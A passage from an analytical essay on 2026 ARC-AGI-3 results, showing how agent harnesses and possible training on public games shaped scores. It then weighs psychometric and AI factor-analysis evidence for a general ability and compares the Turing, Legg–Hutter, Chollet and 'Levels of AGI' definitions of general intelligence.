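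By late August, several systems had finished the public set. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system that its researchers had first used to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. It completed all 183 levels of the 25 games and scored 100%, using 12% fewer actions than VISTA, a rival system. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports the same score for an agent that used GPT-5.6. The harness of Zeng, Wang and colleagues had reached about 99%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a system that keeps the whole history in a file and retrieves only the relevant parts. According to the research behind that design, two more specialised harnesses, Schema and WorldModeler, reached similar scores but used four to six times as many billed tokens, the units of text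 that companies charge for.

GPT-5.6 therefore scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 100% on the same 25 games, depending on the harness. Because these games are public, anyone can study them before building a harness, so the 100% score doesn't show that the model could play perfectly all along and only needed the right software.

The Foundation demonstrated the problem with its own program, which has no intelligence and scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people. Real harnesses are far less crude, but information about the games can still get into them. In Bedi's project, which lets agents learn from one another, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% using manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written. Writing a good manual is impressive, but an agent that starts with one has the instructions that ARC-AGI-3 is designed to withhold, so its score doesn't measure interactive generalisation.

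The public games also seem to be easier for models. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model 4.9% on the public set and 1.4% on the semi-private one, and Sol's official score was also higher on the public set. These results fit the Foundation's original description of the sets better than its current testing policy, which describes the public games as harder. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that outside teams report their own scores on the public games and that ARC Prize normally doesn't verify them.

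NVIDIA also compares scores from different sets of games in its headline claim that Opus 5 rose from a 30% baseline to 100%. The 30% is the model's official score on the semi-private games, but AVO played the public ones. Some of the 70-point gain may come from the change of games.

None of this undermines OpenAI's experiment in the same way. If Sol had trained on some of the public games, that should have helped it under both harnesses, and two general-purpose settings leave little room for building in solutions. Public games are therefore reasonable for measuring the effect of a setting, though they are a poor test of how well a system copes with something new.

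### From half a percent to 100%

In March, the Foundation's policy did not allow a special harness for official scores, because it reasoned that a future AGI would not need outside help designed for the task. Chollet partly departed from this position in his July reply to OpenAI. He accepted that letting each company use its own general settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if the company reports the settings and the cost.

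ARC Prize changed its policy with GPT-6 Astra in September and now reports results under two labels. Standard results come from a minimal harness that is the same for every company's model. Provider Adapter results come from a harness that also keeps private reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that the model's maker provides. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had partly anticipated this in the spring. It predicted that the most general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in the companies' own products, much as step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model.

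The table shows how scores on the semi-private games changed during 2026.

| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
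| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.8, which scored about 1.5% in a run that cost roughly $10,000, belongs between the first two rows. The 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from ARC Prize's own results, dated 17 November. The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal, who covered the results the Foundation released on 4 December.

Small differences between the early scores mean little, because the ARC Prize Foundation changed its scoring rules in April and its prompt around the release of Opus 4.8. It had noticed that GPT and Gemini models responded differently from others to the prompt's original wording. But neither change could explain a rise from below 1% to above 60%.

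*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) criticises a comparison, widely shared at Astra's launch, of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra had used the Provider Adapter, while Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both with the Standard harness, which is still an eightfold rise in less than two months.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings under each harness. Costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

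| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The maximum reasoning setting was the cheapest under both harnesses, even though more reasoning usually costs more. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns, and each turn costs money.

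Under the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize offers no explanation. One possibility is that a model with no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At the low setting, some of that work may move into the private reasoning, which the harness discards. If this is right, the visible replies should be longer with reasoning switched off, and ARC Prize could check that in its logs.

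ARC Prize also compared the 167 cases in which Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning setting under both harnesses. The adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. With 80 public and semi-private games and six settings, there were 480 possible cases. Since the adapter runs solved almost all of them, the 167 shared wins suggest that Astra left well over half of the cases unfinished under the Standard harness. Its lower scores there came mostly from unfinished games rather than slow wins.

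With the adapter, Astra was more efficient than its scores indicate. It took about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Level scores are based on the squared ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that took exactly half as many would earn 400% on a level, but scores are capped at 115% per level and 100% per game.

### Why the scores rose

In July, Alberto Romero wondered whether the low scores would matter little once models had better memory or a greater capacity to understand games whose rules they don't know. Sol's 7.8% reflected a fault in the test if models had the ability all along, but a real deficiency in Sol if models only acquired it over the summer. A less flattering possibility is that companies began training their models on games of this kind.

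The harness experiments show that memory was part of the problem. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 percentage points, and the adapter raised Astra's on the semi-private games by 37. But changing the model made a larger difference, since Astra, with only its own notes, scored 55 points higher than Sol had under the same harness. Memory can't explain this gain unless good note-taking counts as memory. Sol also remained far below the human baseline after OpenAI restored its reasoning. So both explanations are partly right, and Sol lacked something besides memory in July.

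ARC Prize could settle how much by running Sol on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. A score near 90% would mean the missing memory had caused nearly all of the July failure, while a score near the 22% estimated above would mean most of the ability came later. ARC Prize's results still list only the 7.78% score for GPT-5.6.

It is much harder to tell whether the new ability is general or came from training on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls training on imitation games domain-specific overfitting, and the Foundation suspects that something similar affected the two earlier benchmarks. The companies had time and material for such training, because three of the games had been public since July 2025 and the public set now comes with 342 recordings of people playing. According to Faisal, an entry by the research company Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, so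 systems prepared for these games can do well on ones that remain secret.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 between September and November, but smaller models from other companies did not. ARC Prize gives Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's October model scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because one would see this pattern whether the richest companies had paid for special training or the ability appears only in the strongest models, however they acquire it.

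Some evidence suggests that Sol could already handle new games in July. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, in which Sol, running in Codex, won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but it is a sequel to a very popular game and the cards have their effects written on them, so the player doesn't have to work out the rules from scratch.

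Games that ordinary people find about as hard as ARC-AGI-3, but that look and work differently, would provide better evidence. They might use continuous movement or hidden information. If Astra did much worse on these, its ability would be specific to ARC's format. The Foundation could also search Astra's notes for rules recorded before Astra had seen any evidence for them, much as the Foundation once found Gemini using ARC's colour code. The search would be incomplete, because the adapter stores the model's private reasoning in a form that the Foundation can't read. OpenAI could answer the question most easily by describing Astra's training data.

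Until someone runs such tests, it is reasonable to believe that Astra is much better than Sol at learning small turn-based puzzle games, including ones it has never seen. How far this extends to other unfamiliar environments is unknown. Special training would make a high score weaker evidence of a general ability to learn, though the ability to learn these games would still be real, since people also get better at new games by playing old ones.

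### The model or the system

Constantin's title goes too far in crediting Astra's score to the harness and not to the model. The Provider Adapter contains no rules or strategies for any game. It stores the model's earlier reasoning and gives it back to the model, and the same kind of software helped Sol much less. The Foundation's replay program, by contrast, contains all the solutions and would get the same score with no model attached.

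Most harnesses fall somewhere between these two, and they can usefully be compared by what they supply that the human testers did not have. The testers could remember their own thoughts, so the Provider Adapter is closer than the Standard harness to the conditions they played under. They did not have a code interpreter, as ARC Prize pointed out when it let Astra write and run programs for TU93 and other games. It described those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Standard harness has the advantage of putting every company's model through the same procedure. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Perhaps it should, but few people could solve them if they lost their train of thought after every move and had only a notebook to go on.

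The same standard applies to mathematics. The cycle double cover proof came from a model given a demanding prompt and run as up to 64 cooperating agents. The 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 came from one agent that lost its reasoning after every move. These were different systems built on the same model, but premise 1 requires a single system that both proves the conjecture and fails the games. Nobody has published a test of the 64-agent system on ARC-AGI-3 or of the single-agent system on the conjecture.

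The proof and Sol's 38.3% score are the closest to a fair comparison, because OpenAI chose the conditions to suit the model in both cases. Together, they show a system that settled a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve for half a century, but was somewhat worse than the average person at puzzle games. That combination would not be very surprising in a human mathematician.

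## Whether one general ability lies behind both skills

Premise 2 holds that a system that fails simple puzzle games lacks general intelligence. One reason to believe this is that theorem proving and puzzle games both draw on a single ability, so a machine with plenty of it would be good at both. But this reason is a problem for anyone who also accepts premise 1, because the stronger the evidence for a single ability, the less likely it is that anyone will build a machine with only one of the skills.

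### Why people's test scores rise together

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists have since found the same pattern in many populations. In a typical set of tests, a single weighted sum of the scores accounts for 40–60% of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ.

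Spearman's explanation was a general factor, g. In its simplest form, a person's score on test i is

```
score_i = a_i × g + s_i
```

where g is the same for every test, s_i covers luck and whatever ability only test i requires, and a_i is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on g. If the scores and g are in standard units and the s terms are independent, two tests correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.75 give a correlation of 0.6.

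Suppose scores on a test of mathematics and a test of unfamiliar games follow the normal curve and correlate at 0.6. Someone scores three standard deviations above average in mathematics, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. Their expected score on the games is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above average. Game scores among people with that mathematics score vary around 1.8 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The average game score is 1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25 times that spread below their expected score, so about 1% of them would score below average on the games.

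The machine in Premise 1 fails nearly all the games, which is much worse than scoring slightly below average. If we take that to mean two standard deviations below average, our mathematician has about a one in a million chance of doing that badly. These chances depend heavily on the correlation between the two skills. If it were 0.3, about 17% of such mathematicians would be below average at the games.

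Other psychologists explain the correlations without a general factor. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests is enough to produce them. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities of equal importance, and each test uses a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60 = 0.6, even though the model contains no general ability. Two more recent theories are mutualism and process overlap theory. In mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow, as when a large vocabulary makes reading easier and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In process overlap theory, different tests use some of the same mental processes. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", which is a pattern in the scores, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes the pattern. Psychologists who hold these rival theories accept that the pattern exists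 but deny that it has a single cause.

If Thomson was right, an engineer could in principle build a machine with all 60 of the abilities that proof requires and none of the other 40. It would have about 36 of the 60 abilities that games require, and it could fail completely at games if one of the missing abilities was essential.

Studies of how people differ also can't detect an ability that nearly everyone has. Nearly every adult understands that a hidden object still exists, for example, so this understanding adds nothing to the spread of test scores. The ARC-AGI-3 games rely on this kind of core knowledge. A machine could lack it altogether, and we couldn't predict that from a century of human test results.

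### Savants

Savants are people with a developmental disability and one extraordinary skill. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert, who studied them for decades, estimated that about one autistic person in ten has such a skill. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, remembered thousands of books and could name the weekday of almost any date. He couldn't button his own clothes and had great difficulty with abstract ideas. His overall IQ was 87, but his results on the separate parts of the test ranged from superior to severely impaired.

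Profiles like Peek's would be extremely rare if scores followed the normal curve exactly, so the one-in-a-million figure is probably too low for people. But savant skills are mostly in a few areas, such as music, drawing, arithmetic and the calendar. Naming the weekday for a date requires only 14 calendars, because a year can start on any of seven days and may or may not be a leap year. Anyone who knows those calendars and which years use each one can give the answer. No such table exists for open problems in mathematics. Savants are good evidence that a narrow skill can exist without much general ability, but theorem proving may not be a narrow skill.

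### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers have applied Spearman's methods to AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests, and found high correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median was nearly as high, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

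Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. Of the 421 configurations Zhu started with, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Krakauer's figure of 90% is higher, but it comes from 19 models and five benchmarks. Those 19 models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to much stronger reasoning models, and a range that wide raises correlations.

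| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 74.5% of the variance that benchmarks share |
| Epoch AI | not stated | drawn from a set of 39 | about half of variance |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which bears most directly on proof and games. Its main component gives positive weight to both FrontierMath and Balrog, a benchmark made up of video games, so models that were better at one tended to be better at the other. Once that component is removed, a second, smaller one gives positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer over many steps, and to a benchmark based on the factory-building game Factorio. It gives negative weight to tests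 of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. This second component is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, while GPT-5 scored lowest.

Among models of equal general capability, those that did better at Factorio tended to do worse at very hard mathematics, as we would expect if the two skills were partly separate. The evidence is thin, though, because the second component was only borderline significant and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

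The number of factors also depends on the method. Zhu cites Ryan Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors in 29 models, and Aviya Maimon and colleagues, who found eight in 60. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI systems may need a different collection. The psychologists' work produced a well-known hierarchy with g at the top and broader and narrower abilities below it. A 2025 proposal to score AGI on ten abilities borrows from this hierarchy.

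Krakauer thinks the general factor in AI may be breaking up. On four benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. A second component seemed to separate skill at long searches from breadth of recall. However, the later group contained just four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm anything.

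None of these analyses included ARC-AGI-3. Even if they had, a strong general factor would be compatible with premise 1, because factor analysis compares models with each other, not with people. Suppose the best model scores 0.5% on the games, the worst scores 0.01%, and the models rank in exactly the same order in mathematics. The scores would be strongly correlated, but every model would still fail games that ordinary people solve.

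### A shared ability, or just newer models

Newer models are usually better at everything, because companies have more data, more computing power and better methods than they had a year earlier. Two quite unrelated skills would correlate if both improved every year. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.79, which is the average in Zhu's data, and each correlates at 0.7 with release date, a figure invented for this example. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of date is

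```
(0.79 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.30 / 0.51 ≈ 0.59
```

Zhu made this kind of adjustment for all 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the first factor. After the adjustment, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the plausible range for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu also notes that adjusting for the scale of the models on an older leaderboard lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Both results suggest that models have something in common beyond being new or large.

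But what they have in common could be a well-funded developer. The adjustment may also remove too much, as Zhu recognises, because the yearly improvement is real. If companies were increasing one general ability every year, subtracting the effect of date would also subtract much of that ability.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who increases it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as mild evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

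Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a benchmark when it launched, and GPT-5.6 Sol's uneven results in July seemed to fit the contingent world. The autumn's models were excellent at both mathematics and the games, which fits the deep world, but also fits a contingent world in which the companies had decided to train for such games.

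A company could train one model further on only Lean proofs and compare its scores on unseen games before and after. This experiment would be more informative than correlations. Higher game scores would be direct evidence that the skills share something. If only the proofs improved, premise 1 would look realistic.

The existence of a shared ability is currently too uncertain to support premise 2. A better argument for the premise is that learning unfamiliar things is part of what "general" means. This argument is about the definition of intelligence, so it would hold even if proof and games had nothing in common.

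### Moravec's paradox and jagged ability

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because our ancestors evolved these abilities over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. If Moravec was right, how easy a task feels to people is a poor guide to how much ability it takes, and it is less surprising that a brilliant theorem prover could fail a simple game.

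The experiments by Haznitrama and colleagues partly fit this account. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was a matrix puzzle, which involves finding the missing item in a grid of patterns. People had scored 81% on the version with pictures, while a small group of volunteers scored about 44% on a version with letters and symbols. The models did better with text. On a test of searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a written description accompanied the picture, although the description contained no new information. For eight of the ten models, the difficult conditions had little in common with those that were difficult for people, or were the opposite.

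The third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was the closest to ARC-AGI-3. The player matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. The models did best on this test, and several reached the human range. They could evidently discover a hidden rule by acting, at least when there were only three or four possible rules. Moravec's paradox therefore explains their trouble with pictures better than it explains the low scores on ARC-AGI-3, where models receive the grid as text.

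There was also a sign of a separate ability. Models' scores on the picture puzzles were barely correlated with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09) but strongly correlated with their scores on ARC-AGI-2 (0.87). The first correlation is based on at most ten models and the second on six, so both could easily change.

A general weakness of Moravec's paradox is that people notice the surprising cases and don't talk about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Epoch AI suspects a similar bias with benchmarks, since the ones on which top models do badly attract the most attention. ARC-AGI-3 is a clear example, because its makers wanted games that were easy for people and hard for AI.

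Moravec's account predicts roughly where the gaps in a system's abilities will be. "Jagged" ability is a looser idea that only describes those gaps. The term became popular through a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues with 758 management consultants. Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and better on a range of ordinary tasks. On another task that looked about equally hard, but which the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities, those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

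Jagged ability and a strong general factor can exist together. If a factor explains 75% of the variance on a benchmark, scores still vary around the factor's prediction with a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.5 times the benchmark's own. About one score in 20 will then miss the prediction by at least one full benchmark standard deviation. A model tested on 40 such benchmarks would have about two misses of that size, and the general factor couldn't be used to predict which two.

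### Tufa Labs and the reverse case

Most people who solve the ARC-AGI-3 games could not prove a research theorem, so skill at the games doesn't require advanced mathematics. It is less clear whether a machine could play well with no mathematical ability. The obvious candidate for such a machine is Tufa Labs' system, which won the 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%. According to Faisal, the winning programs are open source and can run offline, so they don't depend on a large commercial model such as Astra.

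In its post on the first milestone prize, ARC Prize describes the Duck, the entry that had put Tufa ahead by 30 June. The Duck runs Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available language model small enough for the team to run locally. Its harness turns the state of the game into Python variables. The model reasons about them, writes and runs code, takes an action, looks at the result, and starts again. It can study the grid as a picture or as text, or zoom in on one region. When the record of the game gets too long, the harness deletes the oldest messages. Tufa attributed its progress to better underlying models and the use of pictures. Tools the team had made by hand for the games lowered the score.

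Unlike a chess program, the Duck is built around a general-purpose language model. So were the entries in second and third place, which both used Google's Gemma-4-31B. Since such models can also do some mathematics, the Duck can't show that game skill exists without mathematical skill. If anything, Tufa's experience favours the deep world, because a better general model helped more than special tools did. The final entry may have been different, since the team had at least three more months to work on it.

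The Duck suggests that a model can play well without being close to the best at mathematics. Psychologists treat a pair of opposite cases, such as one patient who can speak but not understand and another who can understand but not speak, as evidence that two abilities are separate. They call such a pair a double dissociation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Tufa's winner, which has not proved a famous theorem, look like such a pair, but they played different sets of games with very different harnesses. Another agent that used GPT-5.6 also finished every public game. A fair comparison would put Sol in Tufa's harness and give both models the same mathematics problems.

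StochasticGoose, an earlier Tufa program, comes closer to game skill without mathematics. It won the 2025 preview contest with 12.58%, completing 18 levels across three private games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. It had no language model, so it couldn't read or prove a theorem. But it relied on trying a great many actions, and it did badly once the scoring took the number of actions into account. Faisal mentions another small system, with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and no previous training, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It probably can't do mathematics either, but those puzzles are static. The systems known to learn new games in about as few actions as people are all built around a general language model. Perhaps nothing else will work, or perhaps few people have tried hard to build an alternative now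 that general models do so well.

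## Rival definitions of general intelligence and what each says of such a system

Premise 2 is that a system that fails unfamiliar puzzle games lacks general intelligence. Whether this is true depends on how general intelligence is defined, and the best-known definitions lead to different conclusions about a machine, here called the prover, that proves new theorems but can't learn a simple game. The prover receives every frame of a game in a form it can process, but still fails nearly all the games that ordinary people solve.

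### Turing's conversation test

In *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. He wrote that if the answer to the original question depended on how people use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

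In modern versions of the Turing test, the interrogator usually talks to a machine and a person and has to pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people for such a test, in which each interrogator had five minutes to text with a human and an AI system at the same time. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to pose as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, so they weren't simply guessing.

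The usual objection is that the test measures how easy people are to fool. The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something they thought any AI would know, so showing its mathematical ability could hurt the prover's chances of passing.

A defender of the test can reply that these faults come from using short chats and untrained judges. Turing wanted the questions to cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", as Jones and Bergen point out, and a more determined interrogator can ask harder ones. Their data give this reply some support, since interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried a standard trick for making a chatbot ignore its instructions.

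The prover could pass a five-minute Turing test, because nobody would ask it to play a game. GPT-4.5 passed one a year before much stronger models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. But a patient interrogator could type out the screens of a small invented game and ask both witnesses to play it, and the prover's play would then show that it was the machine. So premise 2 is false if passing the test as people have run it is enough for general intelligence, but it could be true if general intelligence requires passing a longer, more demanding version.

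### Performance in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for dogs, flies and robots as well as people. They reviewed experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made this exact:

```
Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of   2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)
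```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action |
| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen "reference machine" |
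| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Half the reward in the first counts 64 times as much as all the reward in the second.

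Specialised systems score poorly on this measure. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and could do nothing else. They argue that a crude program that kept a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed would score higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

The formula ignores how an agent produces its actions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes Turing's test by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and he argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that a similar machine could score highly on their measure. They don't mind, because they were hoping to describe a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments.

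Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and they compare theirs with the definition of a random sequence. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of statistical tests, somebody could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. They think it is better to define the idea properly and accept that tests can only approximate it. Legg and Veness later worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

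Hutter himself raised a more damaging objection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the score depends entirely on the choice of reference machine. A suitable choice can bring any computable agent arbitrarily close to the maximum score, or bring AIXI, the ideal agent the measure was built around, arbitrarily close to the minimum.

As a simplified example, suppose that on some reference machine, a one-bit program describes an environment that gives full reward to an agent that only proves theorems, and none to an agent that ever does anything else. This environment has a weight of 1/2. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so the others have a combined weight of at most 1/2, and no agent that behaves differently can score higher than the theorem prover.

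Legg and Hutter pointed out that changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expected that number to be small for reasonable machines. But a change of even 20 bits alters a weight by a factor of about a million. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only "natural" machines, those that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, and concludes that somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter's measure may still rank agents sensibly on an ordinary reference machine, but it isn't the objective standard they wanted.

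The prover would not necessarily score as badly as Deep Blue. If the shortest program for a puzzle game is one kilobyte (8,000 bits) long, the game has a weight of 2^(−8000), and all 135 games of ARC-AGI-3 together have practically no effect on the score. Much simpler environments count for far more. In one that Legg and Hutter describe, the agent earns rewards by alternating between "up" and "down". A language model that can't finish an ARC-AGI-3 game might easily find that pattern, just as several models matched people at discovering the hidden rule in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.

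So the prover's score depends on how widely it fails, and especially on whether it fails in very simple worlds. Proving theorems would add little to its score, because a proof checker also takes a long program to describe. The measure has no pass mark either, and Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Unlike Premise 2, the formula gives no special importance to games that people can solve.

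### Efficiency at acquiring skills

François Chollet's definition comes from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In the summary in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Leaving out some weights and an average over different courses of training, Chollet's formula amounts to this:

```
                                     skill reached × generalisation difficulty
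intelligence = average over tasks of ─────────────────────────────────────────

priors + experience
```

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it has received since. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system's experience prepared it for. The tasks come from a stated scope, which for Chollet is roughly what people can learn to do.

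Suppose two systems each start with 20 units of prior knowledge and become equally good at a game with a difficulty of 1. One needs 80 units of experience and scores 1/100 for the task. The other needs 9,980 units and scores 1/10,000, so it is a hundred times less intelligent on this task. Legg and Hutter would rate the two trained systems equally because their measure doesn't include the training that produced an agent.

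Chollet wanted to stop developers from passing off skill gained through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data as intelligence. Critics reply that his definition gives too little weight to skill. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. An old mathematician who learns slowly but still proves wonderful theorems seems highly intelligent. Chollet's defenders can answer that the theorems come from intelligence the mathematician used earlier, and that a slow learner will fall behind a fast one as soon as something new comes up. This is a good answer for a world that keeps changing, but it doesn't explain why we should call the mathematician less intelligent today.

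Experience is also hard to measure. Nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how much of its enormous training text was relevant to a given task. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem by counting only the actions an agent takes in the game. Its score therefore leaves out experience that Chollet's formula would include, such as earlier training on a million similar games.

Premise 2 fits this definition better than any other, though not perfectly. The prover learns almost nothing from the games, so they contribute almost nothing to its average. But it might be quick to learn an unfamiliar branch of mathematics from a textbook, and tasks like that also count. Chollet's formula therefore gives the prover a lower score, but it doesn't imply that the prover isn't intelligent. That conclusion comes from the Foundation's separate definition of AGI, which requires a machine to be able to learn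 any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that can't learn to play simple games doesn't meet that standard.

### Levels of performance and generality

Legg also helped write the best-known attempt to grade AI systems, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). He and his co-authors reviewed nine earlier definitions, beginning with Turing's test, and traced the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. They hoped levels would help researchers and policymakers discuss progress and risks before any final threshold, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars.

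"Levels of AGI" grades a system's performance and its generality separately. An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "expert" one the 90th, and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system at any of these levels can be narrow, handling a clearly defined set of tasks, or general, handling a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". A general system must perform at a given level on most tasks to be rated at that level, and it may do much better on some.

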